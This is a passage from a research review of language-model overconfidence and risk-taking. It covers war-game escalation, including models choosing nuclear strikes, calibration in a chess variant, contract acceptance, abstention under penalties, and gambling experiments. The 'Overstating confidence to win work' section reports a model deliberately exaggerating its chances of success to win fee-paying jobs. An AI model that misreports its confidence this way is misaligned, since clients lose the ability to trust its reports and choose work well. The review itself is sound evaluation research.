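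Accidents also explain two of the three times a model reached all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes in the other, and the simulation raised both to all-out war. The other time, Gemini deliberately launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn of the scenario with a warning of an imminent first strike.

GPT-5.2 still took a large risk in the game where it chose the final warning. All-out war was the only step above that option on the ladder, so any accident would have led to it. In the other game, an accident would have led to all-out war only if it raised the action by the full three steps.

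The accidents did not cause Gemini's failure to foresee these attacks either. In the game with the tactical strikes, Gemini forecast all-out conventional war, which scores 100. GPT-5.2 chose an action scoring 725, so the forecast was already 625 points too low before the accident raised the action to 1,000. In the other game, Gemini forecast an action scoring 350, while GPT-5.2 chose one scoring 950.

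### Models and military experts

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with people in the same war game. They recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams and advised the American president in a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams. Over two rounds, the teams could choose from 21 actions, including diplomacy, cyberattacks and opening fire.

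There was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 actions, compared with 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models were not always more aggressive than the experts. In the first round, all three were more likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. However, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting. Payne cites this study as finding models significantly more aggressive than people, but Lamparth and colleagues say only that the models "can be more aggressive", depending on the model and its instructions.

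Instructions changed the models' choices in ways unrelated to their chance of success. Lamparth and colleagues ran the simulations with and without three presidential priorities: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and, last, avoid escalating the crisis. Adding these priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o less likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. But describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

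None of this measures overconfidence, because the game had no winner, its designers made sure that no action was clearly best, and the comparison covers what teams did rather than how well they expected it to work. The models were also simulating human teams, so their choices may reflect what they thought American officials would do. To compare overconfidence in models and experts, researchers would have to ask both groups how likely each action was to achieve a stated aim, and use a game that could show whether the action achieved it.

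### Chess with a hidden royal piece

In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) compared what models believed with what they did in a variant of chess. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece, which starts as the king. From the fourth turn, each side can secretly transfer royal status to another of its pieces, and again after 15 more moves. Each turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal. The software recorded which piece was actually royal. The opponent was always the same simple chess program.

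The main test used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 80 games. The model captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal. If its estimates had been calibrated, about 31 or more should have been royal, but only one was. The result was similar in two separate batches of games, with none of 22 royal in one and one of 40 in the other.

| Model | Correct high-confidence captures | Share correct |
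|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer output limit | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50% |

The other models did better, but most of the samples are too small to rank them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct four times out of eight, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 79%, too wide to show whether it was well calibrated.

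Finding the royal piece may have been close to impossible. The chess program transferred royal status at nearly random times, and once transfers were possible, no method Joshi tried, including a specially built tracker, reliably did better than giving every enemy piece the same probability. The model's failure to find the piece is therefore understandable, but its confidence was still unjustified, because a player who cannot tell which of twelve pieces is royal should give each about 8%.

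Looking only at captures makes the model appear somewhat worse than it was, because a piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be the royal one. But Flash-Lite's probabilities were also less accurate than equal probabilities when Joshi scored every turn after the first few.

Another benchmark had already rated Flash-Lite the worst-calibrated of 15 models, so the chess result may reflect a general weakness. Joshi disagrees because about 99% of the model's excess error at captures came from high-confidence forecasts, whereas a generally overconfident model would do badly everywhere. This argument is weak, because a wrong forecast of 70% adds 49 times as much to the Brier score as a wrong forecast of 10%, so a few confident mistakes will dominate the score of almost any overconfident model.

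The model's beliefs also had little visible connection to its moves. Joshi examined 91 captures from turns when Flash-Lite had named at least two pieces as possibly royal. In 74% of them, it captured a piece it had not named. It often captured for ordinary chess reasons, such as winning material. A record of wins and losses can miss this mismatch. In one game, the model gave two pieces probabilities of 70% and 20% of being royal, captured a third that it had given no chance, and won because that piece was royal.

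These probabilities concern the position of a piece, and a player can be badly wrong about that while judging its chance of winning correctly. There seems to be no published experiment in which models state their chance of winning a board game before the first move. It would be easy to run with two copies of the same model, whose forecasts should average 50%, or less if some games end in a draw. Such a game depends on skill, unlike a bet on pure chance, so a model that overrates its ability could forecast a higher chance of winning. The rules decide the winner, so the experiment would not need a jury, as a debate does.

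## Choosing whether to attempt a task when failure is costly

An agent that can turn down work has to decide how likely success must be before an attempt is worth the risk. Suppose it gains G if it succeeds, loses L if it fails and gets nothing if it declines. If its chance of success is p, then

Average payoff from accepting = p × G − (1 − p) × L

A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average payoff, should accept when this is above zero, which means

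p > L / (G + L)

This is the earlier formula for a leader deciding whether to attack, with the value of holding back set to zero. If success is worth 1 and failure is worth −2, the cutoff is a two-thirds chance of success. An agent that believes it has a 70% chance will accept the task, expecting to gain 0.1 on average (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2). If its real chance is 50%, it will lose 0.5 on average (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2).

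Overconfidence leads to a wrong decision only when the cutoff lies between the agent's estimated and actual chances of success. If the penalty for failure were 0.25 instead of 2, the cutoff would be 20%, and the same agent would be right to accept, although it would earn less than it expected.

The rule also assigns no penalty to declining. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty C for declining a question that has an answer, because the user must then look for help elsewhere. This lowers the cutoff to (L − C) / (G + L). In the first example, a penalty of 0.5 would lower it from two-thirds to one-half.

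### Nine contracts in a row

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues told each model that it was a software contractor and offered it nine contracts for Python tasks, one at a time. The model earned $1 for code that passed every test and paid $1 for code that failed any, so the cutoff for accepting was a 50% chance of success. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and its decision in a single line. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. The earlier contracts, code and results stayed in the conversation.

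The tasks were BigCodeBench problems that either every model had solved or none had. Nine contracts, each solvable or unsolvable, have 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences. The researchers used all of them, so the next contract was always equally likely to be solvable or unsolvable, whatever had come before. A model would break even on average by accepting every contract or by declining every contract. A model that predicted perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

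The prompt warned that some contracts were very challenging, instructed the model to decline any it wasn't confident about, and described accepting a contract and failing as a sign of overconfidence. Even so, all the models remained overconfident, with average forecasts above 50% on the ninth contract.

Results from eight contracts can be strong evidence about an agent's chance of success. An agent with a 90% chance on each contract would fail four or more of the eight only about once in 200 times. Here, a model that accepted every contract failed four of the eight on average. If such a model still estimated a 90% chance of success on the ninth, its estimate would not reflect its record.

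Some models did learn. Claude Sonnet 3.5's average forecast fell only somewhat, but its acceptance rate fell to about 50% by the fifth contract and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. GPT-4.1's forecasts and acceptance rate barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. More capable models tended to learn better, with exceptions such as Claude Opus 4, which did worse than every Sonnet model.

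The models that earned more did so mainly by declining more contracts, not by getting better at identifying the solvable ones. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve at all, and the other successful models' scores rose only slightly. Because half the contracts were solvable,

Average profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

An agent that accepts every contract earns nothing, while one that accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones earns 20 cents per contract. A stricter cutoff can therefore raise profits even if the forecasts do not change, as it did for agent B in the first section.

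A model learned the result only when it accepted a contract. This feedback can correct an agent that accepts too often, but an agent that declines too often gets little evidence of its mistake.

### How risk aversion can hide overconfidence

A risk-neutral contractor would accept any contract for which it put its chance of success above 50%. The models typically required a higher chance. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, a preference for a safer option over a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average payoff.

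To estimate its strength, they grouped the contracts by how much the model had earned so far, from −$8 to $8. In each group they found the stated probability that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. They assumed that a model at this cutoff, c, is indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value the model places on having earned w dollars, then

c × u(w + 1) + (1 − c) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

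Setting u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1 determines the other values. For example, if a model that has earned nothing has a cutoff of 70%, u(−1) is −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so losing a dollar matters about 2.3 times as much to the model as gaining one. By this method, every model was risk-averse at every level of earnings, though most were less so after losing more than $2. Barkan and colleagues compare this pattern to a weak form of prospect theory, in which people become more willing to gamble when they are losing.

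They conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated chances of success, for two reasons. The first is that the cutoffs matched nearly all the decisions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that accepts 90% of contracts would match a cutoff of zero 90% of the time. The second is that all the models preferred more money to less. But the equation guarantees this for any cutoff between 0 and 1, because it makes each extra dollar worth (1 − c)/c times as much as the one before, and that ratio is always positive.

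A model may also have a high cutoff for reasons other than a dislike of risk. The prompt told models to decline when they weren't confident, so they may have been following instructions. A model might also discount its own forecasts. If it says 80% but acts as though its chance were 50%, it will have a cutoff of 80% even if it is risk-neutral. Gambles with known odds avoid this second problem because the model doesn't have to estimate its own chance of success.

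Whatever its cause, a cautious cutoff can hide overconfidence. Sonnet 3.5 accepted about half the contracts, as a perfect forecaster would, but its forecasts were much too high. Someone who saw only how many contracts it accepted might have thought it was well calibrated.

Exaggerating losses offsets overconfidence less well when the penalty for failure is large. Suppose an agent overestimates its chance of success by 15 points and treats each loss as twice its actual size. When success earns 1 and failure loses 1, doubling the loss raises the lowest chance of success the agent will accept from 50% to 67%, which roughly offsets its overconfidence. When failure loses 9, doubling the loss raises that cutoff only from 90% to 95%. If the agent's real chance is 82%, it believes its chance is 97%, accepts the task and loses 0.8 on average. An agent that chooses well in a test with small penalties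 may therefore take bad risks when penalties are large.

### Does stated confidence guide the choice?

Barkan and colleagues' models wrote their forecast and decision on the same line, so a model may have chosen its decision to match the number it had just written. Confidence measurements are more informative when taken before the model knows it can decline.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, from March 2026, tests whether models use their confidence to decide when to answer. Models first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers measured confidence by the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer and by asking the model how confident it was. They then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, and was more likely to abstain when its confidence had been low in the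 first round. In all four models tested, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the probability assigned to the answer.

The researchers also altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated how this activity differed between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained 28% of the time without this change, 66.5% when they shifted its activity towards low confidence, and 7% when they shifted it towards high confidence.

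This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it may not be purely confidence in the answer. The researchers selected the two groups of questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so the difference they added could partly be a tendency to abstain. They also did not change the model's stated confidence, so this test does not show that the stated number has any effect.

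A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), suggests that stated confidence and willingness to act have a common source. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. They learned only afterwards that they could either show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Their ratings usually predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In the four models without reasoning, the AUROC for predicting the choice was typically higher than for predicting correctness, by 0.13 when models rated their confidence in words and by 0.20 when they gave a number. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer. If so, a model's decisions can match its stated confidence even when both are wrong.

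### When the penalty changes

Those experiments show that models are more likely to act on answers in which they have higher confidence. A good decision-maker should also require more confidence when a mistake would have worse consequences, but in most tests models made this adjustment badly.

In January 2026, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tested ten models on questions where a right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure when the penalty is 10 points, and at least 99% sure when it is 100. But raising the penalty barely changed how often the models abstained or how confident they said they were.

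The table shows how five of the models scored on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The researchers scaled the scores to allow for the size of the penalty. A model that declined every question would score 0. The last column shows the score when the researchers applied the acceptance rule to the model's stated confidence instead of letting the model decide.

| | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with the rule | Score from the model's decisions | Score from applying the rule |
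|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

GPT-5 nano was on average only about half sure of its answers, but usually gave them even when it needed to be more than 90% sure. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. When the researchers made the decisions for them using their stated confidence, all ten models' scores improved but stayed below zero. The models therefore failed to act on their stated confidence, which was also too high for acting on it to produce a positive score.

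*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* found that three models answered too often when the risk was high and, to a much smaller extent, refused too often when it was low. The models were given difficult science questions with four options. When a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, they should have refused every question, but they refused only 6% to 42%. When a right answer earned eight points and a wrong one lost one, even a random guess would gain 1.25 points on average, yet the models still refused 3% to 6% of the questions.

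The models seemed able to calculate an average payoff but rarely did so on the science questions. Only four of 100 sampled responses to those questions included the calculation, compared with 95 of 100 when the task was to pick one of four boxes, one of which held a prize. In one response, a model gave its answer a 95% chance of being correct, with one point to gain and eight to lose. It reasoned that the possible loss outweighed the gain, although answering was worth 0.55 points on average (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8).

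Models scored better when the researchers asked for an answer, a confidence rating and a decision in three separate requests, in that order. With one point to gain and eight to lose, this raised the average score of six models on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31, on a scale where 1 means answering everything correctly. Listing the same three steps in a single request barely helped, with an average of −3.43. The models would have scored 0 by refusing every question, so even with the best method they answered far too often.

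A model can abstain often without responding to the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention, by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 without it. Some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence in the answer stayed the same.

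Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct and asked whether to give it, which meant they did not have to estimate anything. Their choices still barely depended on the threshold, so poor self-knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, at least for these small models.

More capable models also don't reliably make better decisions about when to answer. Among the 20 models in UtilityBench, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, compared with 61% for GPT-5. But it correctly declined only 62% of the questions that lacked necessary information or rested on a false premise, compared with 80% for GPT-5. Their overall scores, which took account of how serious each kind of mistake was, were nearly the same, at 0.730 and 0.735. Turning on reasoning in four models made all of them better at answering and worse at declining. However, flawed questions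 made up half of the benchmark, probably a much higher share than in ordinary use, and this favours cautious models. The benchmark also tests whether models decline because they recognise a flaw in the question, which is different from recognising their own limits.

### Choices that require no stated confidence

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) used a game instead of asking models how confident they were. Models could answer each question themselves or pass it to a teammate, and the goal was for the team to get as many questions right as possible. Before the game, each model saw how the teammate had done on 50 other questions. The best strategy is to answer when the model's own chance of being right is higher than the teammate's success rate.

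Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, so he could check whether they kept the ones they could answer. Many did so better than chance, but the link between keeping a question and being able to answer it was weak. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one), it never exceeded 0.3 after he accounted for visible features of the question, such as its topic and length. Where he could measure a model's uncertainty from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, its choices were more closely related to that uncertainty, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. This suggests that the first link was weak partly because the models' confidence was a poor guide to correctness, not only because they failed to use it.

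The models also relied on how difficult a question looked. Together, a question's visible features and a model's estimate of how many college-educated people would get it right often predicted the model's choice at least as well as its own earlier results did. Some of these cues were misleading. For example, several models were more likely to skip factual questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at answering them.

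Most of the models passed more questions to their teammate when the teammate was stronger, but some rarely passed any, even when the teammate had answered everything correctly. OpenAI's models showed a significant bias towards answering in all but one of their tests. In such a game, a model that prefers to answer can look overconfident even if it judges its chances accurately.

If a model could tell which questions to keep, the team could do better than either member alone. Only the team with Claude Sonnet 3.5 did, on two of the four question sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points. The same version had learned to decline contracts in Barkan and colleagues' experiment.

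### Why the studies disagree

The most important difference between the studies is whether they varied the stakes. Suppose a model accepts any contract it is more than 80% sure of completing. If every contract wins or loses a dollar, the model will look perfectly consistent, because its decisions match its confidence. If the penalty rises to $10 and the model keeps the same cutoff, it will accept contracts it is between 80% and 91% sure of completing, all of which it should decline. Barkan and colleagues never varied the stakes, so their result is compatible with the results of studies that did.

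The March 2026 study, however, did vary the cutoff. The researchers told GPT-4o to abstain below a given level of confidence, and it abstained more as that level rose. But it was too cautious overall. When it was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at an instructed threshold of only about 46%. One difference is that this prompt stated the required confidence, while the January study gave a penalty that the model had to convert into a cutoff. But Moon also stated the required confidence and found almost no response.

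Model size and prompt wording may explain the rest. Moon's main models were far smaller than leading commercial ones. He notes that four leading models did abstain more as the threshold rose in an earlier test, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had always abstained. In the March study, the prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. Their result therefore shows only that Gemma can respond to a threshold when given a suitable prompt.

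The studies also differed in how strongly they encouraged models to decline. Barkan and colleagues told them to turn down contracts they weren't confident about and reminded them of their failures. In the first part of the March study, the prompt included the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry" and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all had one. When the model decides may matter too, because a model offered a contract chooses before doing any work, while a model answering a question may already have an answer it would have to discard.

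Together, the results suggest that models tend to act when they are more confident, but often don't require more confidence when the penalty for failure is larger. Repeating the contract experiment with several penalties, and asking for the model's confidence before revealing the penalty, would test this directly. Someone who delegates work is safer asking for the agent's confidence, correcting it using the agent's past results, and then applying the rule themselves.

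### Overstating confidence to win work

In the contract experiment, the model that estimated its chances of success also bore the loss when it failed. A hired agent may instead collect its fee whether or not the work succeeds. Its loss from failure, L, is then zero, which makes its cutoff zero too, so it gains from every job it gets. If clients choose agents by their stated confidence, such an agent has a reason to overstate its confidence.

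Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analyse this situation. A client can do a job herself, at a cost of e, and be sure of success. Or she can pay an agent a smaller fee, c, and risk failure. If a finished job is worth r to her, she should delegate when the agent's chance of success satisfies

p > 1 − (e − c) / r

Suppose a job is worth $10 to a user, who can do it herself at a cost of $6 or pay an agent $2 to try, whether or not it succeeds. She should delegate if the agent has more than a 60% chance of success. An agent with a 30% chance won't get the job if it reports that chance honestly. If it claims 90% and she believes it, it earns $2, but her average gain falls from $4 to $1.

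The prospect of future work gives the agent some reason to be honest, but Arghal and colleagues prove that complete honesty cannot be a stable outcome in a two-round version of the game. If the client believed that the agent was always honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation. She also sees how well the agent performs only when she hires it.

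The researchers put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task, so any exaggeration could not come from misjudging its own ability. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It almost never understated its chances, claiming high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete.

When the model expected one report to earn more than the other, it chose that report 95% of the time. It still exaggerated less than the theory predicts, partly because it estimated that a claim of high confidence had only a 68% chance of winning the job, when the client always accepted such claims. The researchers had given the model the role of an agent that earns fees, so the 56% does not measure how often models exaggerate without such an incentive.

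A second experiment used real mathematics questions, for which the model had to estimate its own chances. When the researchers asked for these estimates outside the game, the model's confidence averaged 82% and its accuracy was 73%, a gap of 9.6 points. Inside the game, the gap doubled to 19.2 points. About half of the overconfidence that a client would see was therefore present without the game's incentives, and the incentive to win work added the rest.

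In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the models acting as contractors gained nothing by stating high confidence, and they lost money when they accepted contracts they couldn't complete. Their overconfidence is therefore better explained by mistaken estimates than by strategy. Mistaken estimates are also the better explanation for overconfidence in the debates between identical models, because making the forecasts public hardly changed them. Models are overconfident even without an incentive to exaggerate, though such an incentive can make their overconfidence worse.

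A client cannot fully correct for strategic exaggeration by subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate, because exaggeration also narrows the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. In the mathematics experiment, the model's average confidence was 28.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones when the researchers asked directly, but only 13.9 points higher in the game. Among answers it rated at 90% or more, accuracy was 87% when the researchers asked directly and 74% in the game.

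Arghal and colleagues calculated that, given the exaggeration in the first experiment, a client who took every report at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the agent exaggerated, 71% of that loss would remain, because its reports no longer contained the information she needed to choose the right jobs.

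## Risk-taking in gambles decided by chance

The contract experiment could not fully separate a model's attitude to risk from its view of its own ability. Gambles decided by chance help separate the two. Skill does not improve the odds at a slot machine, so overconfidence in its own ability is a poor explanation for a model's large bet. A model can still misjudge the odds, for example by believing that a losing run is about to end.

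Suppose a $10 bet returns $30 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it breaks even when the chance of winning is one-third. If the real chance is 30%, the player loses $1 on average. Someone who misjudges the chance as 35% expects to gain 50 cents on average. Someone who knows the real chance may bet anyway, because a chance of winning $20 seems worth an average loss of $1. An observer who sees only the bet cannot tell which reason the player had.

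### Bankruptcy at the slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models a slot machine with these odds. The study first appeared in September 2025, and its latest version is a paper for the NeurIPS 2026 conference. The model started each game with $100 and could bet or stop in each round. In half of the games, every bet was fixed at $10. In the other half, the model could bet any amount from $5 to $100.

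The researchers also varied the prompt by including or leaving out five additions: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise the reward, a hint about hidden patterns, the size of the payout, and the chance of winning. Combining the 32 resulting prompts with the two kinds of betting gave 64 conditions, and each model played 50 games in each condition.

| | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Average chosen bet | Average rounds, chosen bets | Average loss, chosen bets |
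|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $23.50 | 5.5 | $11.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $10.80 | 7.6 | $7.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 | 3.9 | $27.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $17.60 | 27.5 | $51.77 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 | 28.5 | $59.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | $23.80 | 7.7 | $16.99 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose its own bets, but the bankruptcy rate is a poor guide to how much money a model lost. Gemini went bankrupt more than twice as often as Claude but lost about half as much on average. Gemini made a few large bets, and a single large first bet caused about two-fifths of its bankruptcies. Claude made many smaller bets and lost, on average, about a tenth of the money it bet. A player who bets the whole $100 once goes bankrupt 70% of the time but loses only $10 on average, because the other 30%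 of games end with $300.

### Why choosing the bet matters

With $10 bets, a model must lose at least ten times to go bankrupt, and most models stopped long before that. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a control with the same maximum bet in two versions of the game, one that required the maximum in every round and one that allowed any amount up to it. Averaged over three models, the bankruptcy rate was higher when the model chose the amount, by 7 percentage points with a $10 maximum, 37 with $30, 22 with $50 and 45 with $70. These games used all five prompt additions. Without any of the additions, two of the three models never went bankrupt in either version.

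Models went bankrupt more often when they could make smaller bets, because they kept playing. When the only bet allowed was $70, GPT-4o-mini bet in 36% of games and always stopped after a first loss. When it could choose a smaller amount, it bet in every game and always continued after a first loss. Gemini played all 50 games in both versions, but it staked more per game when it could choose the amount ($282) than when the bet was fixed at $70 ($188).

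A test on LLaMA separated the effect of choosing a bet from the effect of being able to change it. The bankruptcy rate was 2% when every bet was $70, 5% when the model chose one amount at the start and had to keep it, and 85% when it could choose again each round. Raising the maximum bet from $70 to $100 in that last condition made little difference (80%).

Lee and colleagues interpret this as loss chasing, in which gamblers bet more to win back what they have lost. When models chose their own bets, the share of their balance that they bet rose by an average of 58% after a loss. When bets were fixed at $10, the share rose by 10%, only because $10 is a larger share of a smaller balance. The 58% probably overstates loss chasing, because the calculation counts every decrease as zero, so even a model that varied its bets at random would appear to raise them after losses. The share also rose by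 28% after a win.

### Setting a target

In a separate investment game, the models could leave with their money or choose one of three gambles that lost money on average. In the version for LLaMA and Gemma, the safest gamble had a 50% chance of returning 1.8 times the stake, and the riskiest had a 10% chance of returning nine times the stake. Both lost 10% of the stake on average, so choosing the riskier one made the results more variable without improving the average return.

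Asking models to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, while telling them to maximise their reward had no effect by itself. The increase ranged from 33 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to almost nothing for Gemma. Models asked to set a target also chose the riskiest gamble in 38–42% of decisions, up from 26–32%.

The models also differed greatly in how much risk they took. Without a target, Gemini chose the riskiest gamble in 88% of its decisions, Claude in 1.6% and Gemma in 0.9%. Claude still went bankrupt in 21% of these games, which shows that a player who rarely chooses the riskiest gamble can lose everything by playing for long enough.

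A target can make bold bets sensible. Suppose a slot-machine player has $100 and cares only about reaching $300. Betting everything at once gives a 30% chance. Betting $10 at a time until the money reaches $300 or runs out gives only about an 8% chance, because each extra bet adds to the average loss. So even a player who understands the odds perfectly should bet everything, and will usually go bankrupt. But having a target cannot explain why the models raised their targets during play. By a strict count, they did so in 25% to 37% of games with the target instruction.

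### Did the models expect to win?

Lee and colleagues recorded bets, targets and written reasons, but not how likely the models thought they were to win, so their results give only indirect evidence of overconfidence. Among slot-machine prompts with the same number of additions, those that gave both the payout and the chance of winning had bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower. If ignorance of the odds were the main problem, this information should have lowered the rates more.

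In the other comparison, the prompt included a statement that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once maximised the average result. When models chose their bets, this cut the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini and from 15% to zero for Gemma. These two models may not have worked out for themselves that the game was unfavourable, or they may have treated the statement as an instruction to stop. LLaMA's rate fell from 82% to 47%, so it often kept playing even after being told that it would lose on average.

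Some models' choices may depend little on the payoffs. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble with known payoffs. GPT-4o-mini took the gamble 57% of the time when it was worth the same on average as the sure amount, and 54% when it was worth less. A model that barely responds to a difference in value can lose money even if it neither overestimates its chances nor prefers risk.

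The models' written reasons cannot settle the question. Lee and colleagues searched them for phrases about winning money back and, for five of the six models, found more in games where the models chose their bets. Claude wrote, for example, that "even occasional wins can quickly recover losses". But GPT-4.1-mini mentioned the temptation to recover losses only to warn that "increasing bets rapidly can lead to depleting funds if losses continue". A search for the word "recover" counts both as loss chasing. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their search measures wording and that no human readers validated its rules. Even when a reason sounds sincere, the model may have produced it to fit its choice.

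### Bets when the odds are visible

The Cambridge Gambling Task removes most of the uncertainty about odds. A player sees ten red and blue boxes, one of which hides a coin. The player guesses the colour of that box and stakes a share of the available points on the guess. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, June 2025) compared five models with 120 people on this task.

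People staked about 25% when the colours were nearly balanced, and much more as the odds improved. The models almost always picked the more common colour but adjusted their bets to the odds much less than people did. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% whatever the odds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet staked more than 60%, and GPT-4o generally less than 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro typically staked less than 30% but bet noticeably more at the best odds.

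A constant 90% looks reckless, but it may be close to the best strategy for a player who cares only about the average score. If a win pays the amount staked and the chance of winning is p, then

Average gain = stake × (2p − 1)

With six boxes of one colour and four of the other, the probability p of winning a bet on the more common colour is 0.6, and each point staked gains 0.2 on average. With nine and one, each point gains 0.8. Both gains are positive, so staking as much as possible earns the most on average. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did earn the highest scores. A player who carries winnings forward and wants the fastest long-run growth should instead stake a share 2p − 1 of their points, which is 20% at six to four and 80% at nine to one. People's stakes were closer to this pattern.

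Li and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model of choice and concluded that all five language models exaggerated the odds more than people did, treating likely events as even likelier. But they inferred this from the language models' choices, not from stated probabilities, so it may not reflect a mistake about probability. A player who always picks the more common colour, as one should, can look like someone who thinks a 60% chance is nearly certain.

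### Newer models and known odds

Many newer models come close to risk neutrality in simple gambles. Five of the nine models that Marks and Vollberg tested, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. When the two were equal, most models preferred the sure amount.

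In November 2026, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues measured the preference more precisely in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. They offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. The tokens had no value outside the game. The amount at which a model switches from the gamble to the sure option is its certainty equivalent. A risk-neutral model should gamble when the sure amount is 9 and take the sure amount when it is 11, and the study treats about 9.5 as neutral. A lower certainty equivalent means more caution. The researchers also told the models who would receive the tokens.

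| Certainty equivalent, in tokens | The model itself | A person | Another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

Kimi K3 was almost risk-neutral when gambling its own tokens, but when choosing for a person it accepted a sure amount about a fifth below the gamble's average payoff. Some models also became more cautious as the stakes rose. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but accepted about 8% less than the average payoff when it was worth $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% at the lower stake and 24% at the higher one.

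These differences make it unsafe to call language models in general risk-seeking or risk-averse. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that every model it evaluated was risk-averse when choosing investments, though how risk-averse varied between laboratories. Even a single model may not treat large sums of money the way it treats small token gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues also tested only 50:50 gambles, so their results may not apply to long shots like those in the investment game.

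### How a persona changes the risks

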